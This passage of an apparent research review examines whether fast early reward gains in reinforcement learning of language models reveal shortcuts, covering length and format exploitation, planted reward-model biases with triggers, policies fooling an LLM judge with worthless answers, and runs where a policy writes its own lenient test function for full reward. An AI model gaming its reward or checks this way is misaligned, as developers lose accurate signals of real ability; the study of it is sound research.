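p(1 − p) × (α + d)

where d is the average clean score of responses with the feature minus that of responses without it. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and responses with the feature score 0.1 lower. The feature then spreads 20% more slowly than it would if d were zero. If the feature appears in 1% of responses instead of 10%, it spreads about nine times more slowly. Differences in starting frequency could easily outweigh differences in how well the feature goes with task success. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest rarity as the reason why two runs had no onset: polite closings are unusual in instruction-following tasks, and so are rigid formats in answers to complex medical questions.

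Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, controlled the starting frequency directly by fine-tuning policies to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer at chosen rates. They then trained these policies with GRPO on maths problems, using a language model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. They define the *exposure* of each kind as the rate at which the policy produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it, expressed as rewarded responses per training step. For example, in a batch of 256, a kind that makes up 2% of responses and that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of about 2.6.

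In all 12 main runs where the policy learned to exploit the judge, it started with the kind of planted answer that had the highest exposure. Exploitation also began earlier when exposure was higher (rank correlation −0.84). A policy that started without the planted answers never learned to exploit the judge within 300 steps. This is better evidence about timing than CHERRL provides, because Lyu and colleagues assigned the starting rates independently of how easily each kind of answer fooled the judge.

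They also found exploitation only on hard prompts. When the policy rarely solves a problem, a worthless answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only response in its group to receive a reward, and GRPO then gives it a large advantage. On easy prompts, most of the group receives the same reward for correct answers, so a worthless answer gains little advantage. Prompt difficulty also affects how much reward the policy has left to gain, so two runs could have different reward slopes because of their prompts, even if one run learned a shortcut and the other didn't.

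### How fast a shortcut spreads

After onset, shortcuts in CHERRL usually spread quickly. In the health run with planted words, the shortcut's share of high-scoring responses rose from 20% to 60% between steps 93 and 111. The exception was the three-part format in the instruction run, which took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that Qwen3-4B found this format hard to write. To check, they asked the model directly for each feature, over 300 trials. It produced the planted words every time, the tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. This fits their explanation, although a single slow run is weak evidence for a general rule that policies learn features more slowly when they are harder to produce.

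Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made the planted words reach 20% of high-scoring responses at step 80 instead of step 139. The format reached 20% at about step 170 and 30% at about step 311, regardless of the bonus.

A larger bonus might make little difference if the model couldn't produce the format reliably. It would also make little difference if the format were spreading for another reason, such as the clean judge scoring organized answers higher. A run without the bonus, using the same text search to count how often the format appears, could distinguish the two explanations.

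A policy may also learn only part of a bias in its reward. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a bias in a reward model's training data, so that the model preferred a distinctive kind of response when a document contained a trigger. This preference measured 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. After reinforcement learning, the policy's figures were about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17 to 23% as large. According to the paper, this reduction is consistent with training that penalizes KL divergence. A developer who finds a bias in a reward model therefore still has to test the policy to see how much of the bias it has learned.

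### Preference pairs from only two models

Bias also comes from taking DPO's chosen responses from a strong model and its rejected responses from a weaker one. If the two models are a larger and a smaller one from the same family, developers don't need a judge. According to the *delta learning hypothesis*, the difference in quality between their responses is enough to train on, even if neither model is very good.

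*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives a formula for how well a surface feature predicts the label in such data. Suppose the larger model's responses have the feature with probability p_c and the smaller model's with probability p_r, and the two models write independently. Someone who looks only at this feature, and guesses when both responses or neither have it, can identify the chosen response with accuracy

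Acc_f = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

In the earlier example, where the two models use bullet points in 60% and 20% of their responses, the rule of picking the response with bullet points is 70% accurate. In 48% of pairs (0.6 × 0.8), only the chosen response has bullet points, so the rule is right. In another 44%, both responses or neither have bullet points, and a guess is right half the time, which adds 22 percentage points.

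Averages over a whole dataset can hide a stronger shortcut. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points 60 percentage points more often than the smaller one on coding questions and 60 points less often on maths questions, with equal numbers of each. Bullet points then don't predict the chosen response overall, but within each subject they identify it 80% of the time. A policy can tell the subject from the prompt and learn a different rule for each.

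Generating more pairs with the same two models doesn't change the gap between them. Moya and colleagues argue more generally that adding comparisons from the same distribution does not remove DPO's reliance on spurious features. Drawing responses from many models can help, because the model that uses more bullet points will sometimes lose, but it won't remove the bias if stronger models generally use more bullet points.

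To test this, the researchers started from a preference dataset made for the open model OLMo 2, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but created five new versions of the dataset, each with responses from a single pair of models. They then trained several policies with DPO on the different versions. Averaged over these policies and several training settings, reward accuracy was about 27% higher with single-pair data than with the original data.

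The policies' scores on benchmarks of maths, coding, instruction following and other skills improved much less. The table gives the change in average score after training, in percentage points.

| Policy before DPO | Many models, AI judge | Single pair (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
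| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

This is the clearest case in these experiments of a training statistic looking better while the model improved less. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the original dataset was designed for, gained 4.80 points with the original data and lost 0.14 with single pairs.

However, a policy could also reach higher reward accuracy by recognizing quality rather than a shortcut feature. A model with 4 billion parameters usually writes better answers than one with 0.6 billion, so the labels in single-pair data may be more consistent than an AI judge's, and therefore easier to predict from quality. The paper argues that the underlying difference in quality was the same in both versions of the data, but the researchers had replaced all the responses, so they can't be sure. The poor benchmark results are better evidence against this explanation,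 since a policy that had learned to write better answers should have improved more.

Length alone cannot account for those results. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the pairs from Qwen models and 87% of those from Gemma models, compared with 55% in the original data. But in the two sets of pairs from OLMo models, it was longer in only 48% and 44% of pairs, and those sets still produced average gains of 0.5 and 1.0 points over the last four policies in the table, compared with 2.5 for the original data.

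The researchers therefore looked at formatting by training a simple classifier on 11 style features, such as bold text and numbered lists, in answers to school-level maths problems. For one of the OLMo pairs, the classifier separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUC of 0.83. For another pair, which they picked as an extreme case, the AUC was 1.00, a perfect separation.

A policy could have learned to recognize the chosen responses by style, but the classifier doesn't show that any policy did. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the link only indirectly. To establish it, they would have had to change the style features during training, which they considered impractical in a large dataset where the relevant features vary by subject.

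They tested this indirectly by drawing responses from nine models without a judge, using benchmark scores to decide which model's response counted as chosen. This improved the average result for three of the four policies. It supports the explanation, but adding models also changed the quality of the responses and the size of the gap between chosen and rejected ones. The paper reports how high reward accuracy was, but not how early in training the difference appeared. The result is therefore a warning about high reward accuracy more than about rapid early gains.

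### Making the reward steeper at the start

If steep early gains were themselves a sign of trouble, a reward that encouraged fast early learning should produce worse policies. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although its experiments used an ordinary reward model without a planted bias. The paper studies *reward shaping*, which passes the reward model's score through a mathematical function before the training algorithm uses it.

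They recommend a reward with "rapid initial growth followed by gradual convergence". This phrase describes the shaping function, that is, how the shaped reward rises as the reward model's score rises. It does not describe a reward curve over training steps. Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

shaped reward = σ(x), where x = r(policy's response) − r(reference response)

Both responses answer the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(x) is the predicted chance that a judge would prefer the policy's response. The policy begins as a copy of the reference policy, so x starts near zero, where σ is steepest.

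Fu and colleagues compared this with a function that starts slowly, 1 / (1 + e^(−3(x − 3))). Both functions stay between 0 and 1, but they rise at very different points:

| x | Slope of PAR | Slope of slow-start function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO, and another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, compared its answers with those of the starting policy. With the slow-start function, the win rate was lower early on, and the run ended in reward hacking. PAR had the highest win rate of any method after one pass through the data.

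Training can evidently go well with a steep start, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that start. The slow-start function is also much steeper at higher x, and steepest at x = 3. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preference, σ(x), matched the measured win rate only up to about 0.8 (x = 1.4). The slow-start function therefore gave the strongest incentive to raise x where the reward model was no longer reliable, while PAR gave almost none there.

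The slow-start function also gives great weight to unusually high-scoring responses early on. A response with x = 2 gets about 19 times the reward of one with x = 1, compared with only 1.2 times under PAR. The policy would then learn mainly from a few such responses, whose scores are the most likely to come from errors in the reward model. Fu and colleagues don't test this, but it may have contributed to the hacking.

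Fu and colleagues' ordinary PPO run, without shaping, provides more direct evidence about early gains. After one pass through the data, its length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark had collapsed to 0.1%, compared with 70.8% for PAR. Checkpoints saved every tenth of a pass show that the ordinary run had first improved about as much as the PAR run, with a win rate of 70.5% at its best checkpoint, compared with 69.4% at PAR's best.

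In four of the methods, including ordinary PPO, hacking began once the proxy reward reached about 6.0. PAR's reward never reached that level. The level of the proxy reward was thus a better warning of hacking than how fast it rose, though the 6.0 threshold applies only to this reward model.

Part of the collapse may have come from PPO's second network, the critic, rather than from a shortcut feature. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. When they used GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking. The win rate declined slightly towards the end, but so did the proxy reward.

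### Frozen and refitted rewards

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a matched pair of runs to show in more detail how a policy exploits one known feature. The reward comes from demonstrations instead of preference pairs. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers suited to adults or children, and a classifier learned to tell these demonstrations from the policy's own responses. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration.

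The classifier takes only eight numbers as input for each response: AI ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and length. In the frozen run, the researchers fit the classifier only once, while in the other run they kept refitting it to the policy's recent responses. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on the demonstrations and used GRPO for 1,250 steps.

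| | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length in last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate when the reward ignores length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, so the policy's answers were slightly longer from the start. The frozen reward still encouraged it to write far more. By the end, the frozen classifier rated the policy's responses as more like demonstrations than the actual demonstrations in about 92% of comparisons. The first fit probably included few policy responses near 1,480 tokens, so the classifier had little chance to learn that such lengths indicated a response was not a demonstration. Refitting added those examples to its training data as soon as the policy began to write them.

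The last row of the table is strong evidence that length was responsible. When the researchers removed length from the classifier's inputs, the frozen reward did almost as well as the refitted one. They could identify the shortcut partly because the reward had so few inputs. An ordinary reward model reads the whole text, so researchers can't simply remove length and repeat the run.

Refitting the classifier makes the reward curve even harder to interpret, because the same response can earn a different reward at step 1,000 than at step 100. The curve may flatten while the answers are still improving if the classifier has become stricter.

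Whether the policy exploited length also depended on the starting model. When Wiliński and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without fine-tuning it on the demonstrations, the frozen reward did not cause the same growth in length. The policy trained with a refitted reward won 53.4% of direct comparisons with the policy trained with the frozen reward, too close to 50% to establish a difference.

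One possible reason is that the original model had more to learn. In the runs with refitting, the classifier could initially distinguish the original model's responses from the demonstrations fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. For the fine-tuned model, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. A reward fitted to such small differences may depend mostly on accidental ones. If so, the shortcut dominated where the policy had the least legitimate improvement left to make, the opposite of what one would expect if large early gains indicated a shortcut.

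## Early gains from length, style and format in ordinary training runs

In ordinary training, researchers don't deliberately add a bias to the reward, so they don't know beforehand which features raise the reward or by how much. They have to pick a feature they can measure, usually length, and estimate how much of the gain is associated with it.

### Length in PPO runs

Early users of PPO noticed that it made answers longer, and mostly dismissed this as a quirk of the algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) were the first to examine it closely, in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B policies using three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people judged which of the long answers to a question was better. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both a good and a bad reply to each message.

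The researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward in each group before and after PPO. The weighted average of these differences is the reward gain that remains when answers of similar length are compared.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
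| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain was associated with longer answers. Singhal and colleagues compared only the start and end of training, but length accounted for so much of the total gain that it must also have accounted for most of the early rise, unless the policy made some other improvement and then lost it.

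The 2% figure is uncertain because answer lengths before and after PPO hardly overlap on WebGPT, so few groups contain many answers from both before and after PPO. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share rose to 15%. The share on Stack may be high partly because answers there were already close to the length limit before PPO and could not get much longer.

The method also counts any real improvement that makes answers longer as an effect of length, so the share in the bottom row does not estimate how much of the gain was legitimate.

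A second experiment used a reward that depended on nothing except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. The researchers used AlpacaFarm, a tool in which language models replace human judges, to measure how often each policy's answers beat those of the starting policy.

| Answers from | WebGPT: win rate (length) | Stack: win rate (length) | RLCD: win rate (length) |
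|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of 8 from the starting policy | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned one. A judge's bias toward long answers can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest-of-8 answers were even longer but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding would take the policy far from the reference policy, so the way to write more with the least penalty was to be more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

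The reward in that run depended only on length, a shortcut feature, yet the answers seem to have improved. A developer who correctly attributed the gain to length would still have been wrong to conclude that the policy had learned nothing useful.

The same researchers tried several ways to stop PPO from exploiting length. When they penalized long answers or left them out of the updates, the reward often failed to rise. Another method rescaled the rewards with a running mean and standard deviation. On WebGPT, this method raised the reward from −0.45 to −0.05 with answers of 128 tokens, while ordinary PPO reached 0.25 with answers of 230 tokens. The judges picked the rescaled run's answers over those of ordinary PPO 49% of the time, so they showed no clear preference for the longer answers with higher reward. On RLCD, however, the rescaled run lost to ordinary PPO, with a win rate of 41%.

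Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted length and reward during training, comparing an ordinary reward model with one designed to ignore length. To build the second, they trained a large model together with a much smaller one and combined their scores. They added noise to the small model's input so that it could learn little besides crude features such as length. Because the small model already captured these features, training put less pressure on the large model to learn them. The team discarded the small model before PPO.

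Reward rose in both PPO runs. Answers kept getting longer with the ordinary reward model, but levelled off after a slight increase with the other. In one setting, the final answers were 34% longer than the starting policy's with the ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the other. Human judges somewhat preferred the shorter answers, which scored 57% with ties counted as half. The slopes of the two reward curves aren't comparable because the reward models use different scales, but reward can evidently rise steadily with or without a growing reliance on length.

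### Easy and difficult preference pairs

Length came to dominate the reward model even though the longer answer won only 56% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. To find out how, Singhal and colleagues recorded the model's margin (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's) on every training pair from the second epoch onwards. Most margins stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from those pairs. Where the margin was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, both on pairs it got right and on pairs it got wrong.

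If easy pairs teach the model to rely on length, one possible fix is to remove them. The researchers retrained the reward models on about half the data, keeping the low-confidence pairs.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length, all pairs | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Same, without easy pairs | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Reward model accuracy, all pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
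| Same, without easy pairs | 58.8% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| Win rate of resulting policy against ordinary PPO | 44% | 44% | 50% |

The correlation with length fell, but so did accuracy, and on two datasets the resulting policy was worse. The reward model had apparently learned something useful from the easy pairs as well as the length rule. Part of the loss may come from halving the data, and a comparison with a random half would have shown whether it did. Some may also come from the judges' mistakes, which are probably more common among difficult pairs.

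Balancing the data by length worked better on one dataset. The researchers dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. On Stack, the policy trained this way went from 203-token answers before PPO to 148-token answers after it, and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, the reward still correlated with length at 0.62, so balancing the labels didn't remove the reward model's length bias.

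These reward models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on at most 100,000 pairs. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They tracked accuracy separately on pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter one did. Very early in training, accuracy was already 82% on the first group and only 57% on the second. After that, accuracy on the first group hardly changed, while accuracy on the second grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

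This result comes closer than any other from natural preference data to showing that a superficial feature is learned first, but the early gains came from a mixture of length and other features. A model that had learned only to prefer longer answers would have picked the longer one in every pair. This model picked it in 82% of the pairs where people preferred it and 43% of the pairs where they didn't, so it could already tell many good long answers from bad ones.

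Reliance on style also declined. At first the model's choices correlated more strongly with length than the human votes did, but the gap shrank with more data and larger models. Networks in some of the supervised experiments never gave up a simple feature, perhaps because they could memorize the exceptions. Wang and colleagues used each pair only once, so their models could not do this. They write that the pairs with shorter winners forced the model to find a representation that fitted both those pairs and the ones with longer winners.

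The 72-billion-parameter run had another steep stretch much later, after about 12.6 million pairs, when the loss dropped suddenly and the gradient spiked. The researchers think the model improved suddenly because it had found a more general representation of preferences, but they offer no direct test of this, and the drop happened in a single run.

### The early peak in DPO

Park and colleagues' results most closely fit the idea that a fast start reveals a shortcut. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Anthropic dialogue data for two epochs and evaluated it along the way. Within the first 10% of an epoch, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of the model's answers, and its win rate peaked. After that, length and KL divergence kept growing, but the win rate didn't improve.

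For comparison they trained a second model with a version of DPO that discounts length. It adds a term to the reward margin m inside the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

Here |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, and α sets the strength of the correction, which changes each pair's weight in the gradient. At the start of training, m is zero. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one has a weight of σ(−1) = 0.27, while a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of σ(1) = 0.73. The policy therefore learns almost three times as much from the pair that contradicts the length rule.

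With this correction, length barely increased at first and the win rate improved steadily through both epochs. The final model had a higher win rate than the one trained with ordinary DPO, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues propose that ordinary DPO quickly exploited the judge's bias toward long answers and then failed to learn more complex features, which the corrected run learned slowly.

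The judge was GPT-4, which has a bias towards longer answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which GPT-4's win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers. This bias makes the comparison at the end of training more convincing, because the corrected model won more often even though the ordinary model's answers were longer. The early peak is less certain, because doubling the length would have raised the win rate even if the content had stayed the same. It is also not clear why the win rate then stopped rising as the answers grew. GPT-4 may not have rewarded length beyond a certain point, or the content may have got worse while the extra length made up for it.

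Wang and colleagues provide evidence that the judge can affect when scores peak. They used checkpoints of their 72-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best of 256 answers from another model. On AlpacaEval, where scores without a length correction closely followed answer length, the best checkpoint came after 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena-Hard, which instructs the judge to value concise answers, results kept improving until 10 million pairs. A developer using only AlpacaEval would have concluded that the reward model stopped improving very early.

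The correction may also have helped by limiting how far the policy moved. The corrected model ended much closer to the reference policy, so it had less opportunity to overfit. A third run that stayed equally close without a length term would have separated the two effects. Other runs in the same paper suggest that distance isn't the whole explanation. When Park and colleagues combined the length correction with a weak KL constraint, the model wrote answers as short as those of a tightly constrained model without the correction, moved further from the reference policy, and won up to 20 percentage points more often.

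The length-correction result came from a single model size and two small public datasets, and follow-up work by Rafailov and colleagues qualified it. On Reddit summaries, again with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still fell at high KL divergence despite the correction, which may have made the fall worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. Length was therefore not the only cause of the decline. Formatting is another candidate, since it can predict which response was chosen even when length doesn't, as in the OLMo pairs.

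They also measured how much of the implicit reward length could explain on new answers from each trained policy. Length explained far more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, and more in runs with tighter KL constraints. They hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity or a tight KL constraint relies on simple features. The difference between model sizes agrees with the declining reliance on style in WorldPM, and suggests that results from small models overstate how much a large one would depend on length.

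### Whether a fast start predicts a later decline

If fast early gains came mainly from shortcuts, true quality should decline sooner or further in runs that started fast. The experiments on overoptimization offer a rough check, although none of the researchers tested whether the early slope predicts this decline.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the gold score, their stand-in for true quality, in PPO runs:

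gold score = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

The coefficient α mostly describes the initial rise, and β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, mostly describes the later decline. The researchers varied the size of the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A single value of α fitted every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward models got larger. Large and small reward models therefore produced nearly the same early improvement, but policies trained against the small ones declined sooner.

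An example with invented coefficients shows how little the beginning can reveal. With α = 1 in both runs:

| KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.3 | Gold score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 25 | 2.59 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 3.09 | −1.51 |

At a KL divergence of 1, the two runs are indistinguishable. The first is still improving at 100, but the second peaks at about 7 and ends up worse than the starting policy. The formula is unreliable very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, so the runs could differ slightly there. It also describes the gold score, which developers don't usually see. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

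Their theoretical discussion suggests why the early reward gain might be unrelated to the later decline in true quality. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed with a variance of 1. On the idealized path, the error doubles the variance of the reward and so doubles the early slope, while true quality improves at the same rate as it would without the error. Half of the reward gain is illusory from the beginning, yet true quality never falls, however long training continues. The researchers attribute the actual decline mainly to the policy's later move towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

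Two other comparisons in the same study support this. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold score than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so the smaller improvement didn't indicate more or less exploitation. PPO initially needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later reached a higher peak, so the early gap between proxy and gold scores didn't indicate a worse outcome.

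The amount of preference data also seems to matter late in optimization. Aouad and colleagues proposed a limit on true gain in which the number of comparisons matters only once the KL divergence is large. They tested it using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. They optimized with best-of-N sampling and by reweighting responses, so the result may not carry over exactly to PPO.

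In DPO, a fast start and a later decline tend to occur together. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes with seven strengths of KL constraint and three related losses. Under loose constraints, most runs reached their highest win rate after a quarter of the data and then got worse. But the developer chooses the constraint, and a loose one both speeds up early movement and lets the policy drift further afterwards. A correlation between speed and decline across such runs would therefore be useful for prediction, but it would not imply that a shortcut feature caused either.

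They also describe how DPO can fail without any shortcut. Suppose two judges disagree about a pair, so the data contains each response once as the winner and once as the loser. The DPO loss is then equally low whether the policy sensibly splits its probability between the two responses or puts nearly all of it on a third response that is not in the data. In a small simulated task, they observed DPO moving substantial probability to responses outside the data.

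### Learning where to put the answer

Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where a program compares the final answer with the correct one, regardless of the response's length or style. A policy can still make rapid gains here for reasons that have little to do with mathematical ability, and it's debatable whether these gains come from shortcuts.

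One reason is the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before any reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of problems the models solved on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the question | 61.8% | 69.0% |
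| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen's own template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Template from DeepSeek's R1-Zero model | 21.2% | 0.0% |

With the last template, a training run on the 7-billion-parameter model would start with a reward near zero, even though the model solves 69% of the problems when given the bare question. The reward could climb steeply while the policy merely recovered an ability it already had. Liu and colleagues report that a mismatched template can destroy a model's reasoning ability before reinforcement learning rebuilds it. The task requires the model to handle the template, so learning to do so isn't a shortcut, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics either. By contrast, the Llama and DeepSeek models that Liu and colleagues tested answered questions more readily with a suitable template than without one.

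The best safeguard against misreading an early rise in reward is to test the starting model with several prompts before training, which takes little effort. Any gain up to the best of those scores might come from recovering abilities the model already had.

Liu and colleagues also found that responses can grow longer under GRPO even when length isn't rewarded. GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers have the same advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. The update therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and the policy drifts towards long ones. Several widely used PPO programs contained the same division. A developer who saw reward and length rise together might blame a biased reward when the averaging in the loss was the cause. Removing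 the division stopped the steady growth in the length of wrong answers and did not hurt performance.

The program that reads the answers can create another kind of fast gain. Many such programs look for the final answer inside a box, a format common in mathematical text. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined how much this affects reports that training on mathematics also improved a model's general knowledge. Lyu took four published pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning, and had them answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Lyu then scored the same answers twice, once with programs copied from public code and once with a new program that recognized answers with or without a box.

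Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 22.5 percentage points when the public programs scored the answers, but by only 4.0 points when the new program did. About 82% of the apparent improvement therefore came from the answer format. The original models had usually stated their answer in an ordinary sentence, which some of the programs could not read, and the trained models more often put it in the box. Format's share of the gain was 77% when language models read the answers instead, and still 79% when the prompt asked for a box.

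This result compares models before and after training, so it doesn't show when during training the change happened. It also depends on the task and the model. On free-form mathematics problems, both versions boxed nearly all of their answers, and there was almost no gain from format when programs that read only the box scored them. A pair of 32-billion-parameter models that other developers had trained with a different method also showed almost no gain from format.

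Format may still explain part of the gains on mathematics in other runs. Lyu cites work by Shao and colleagues in which rewarding a model for producing a box, whatever it contained, achieved about half the improvement on MATH-500 that the correct reward did. The box is a shortcut feature if developers want a model that solves problems, but part of the task if they want one whose answers their software can read. They can avoid this dispute by reporting separately how often the software finds an answer and how often the answers it finds are correct.

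### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no information. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A random reward has the same average whatever the policy writes, so the reward curve stays flat while accuracy climbs. A gain in accuracy during an ordinary run therefore need not come from anything the reward measured.

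The result didn't generalize well. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and even for Qwen the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. The review lists three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping. Random rewards raise a response's probability as often as they lower it, so without clipping the updates should cancel out on average. Clipping favours tokens that were already likely, which strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, and they think this habit helped it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over different responses) and doesn't extract information from the reward.

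The second explanation is contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If contamination is responsible, random rewards may only have made the model better at recalling answers, which is a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning. The third explanation is that clipping has too small an effect to matter, and that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards.

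The prompt template probably contributed as well. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen gained very little. The paper also found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the untrained model's accuracy, so studies that use it probably underestimate the starting point. Liu and colleagues found that the same model scored 18.4 points lower on MATH-500 with Qwen's template than with no template. That is close to the 21.4 points gained from random rewards, but the studies used different prompts and settings, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

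*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a more general account. In its experiments, random rewards could improve a model when the prompt already elicited some useful behaviour, which a few of the random updates happened to reinforce. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. They conclude that this kind of training makes existing abilities more usable, and propose using it to measure how much a model can improve without feedback about correctness.

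A run with random rewards could therefore serve as a control for an ordinary one. If accuracy rises as fast in the control, the early gain in the ordinary run is weak evidence of what its reward taught the policy, whether a shortcut or a core feature. The control takes as much compute as the ordinary run, but for Qwen on MATH-500 it would have reproduced nearly three-quarters of the gain.

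## Studies that forecast or locate shortcut use from training data

Developers would rather get a warning from records they already have than do a control run. Several groups have tried to forecast reward hacking before or during a run, or to determine afterwards when it began, using inputs such as samples from the starting policy, the model's answers to questions about its task, or changes in the text of its outputs. None of them tested the early reward slope alone as a predictor, and no other study published by early December 2026 appears to have done so.

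### Forecasts made before a run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when a policy would begin to exploit a known loophole. They used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. In most runs, the prompt names a function, run_tests(), that will check the solution, but doesn't show its code, and a policy can earn full reward by writing its own lenient version. A program earns 3 points if it passes either the real tests or this weaker check, plus half a point if it compiles. An exploit therefore earns as much as a correct solution, so the reward curve can't show which of the two is becoming more common.

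The researchers recorded 325 runs with 33 training recipes. A recipe consists of a starting policy, the training prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs exploit the loophole.

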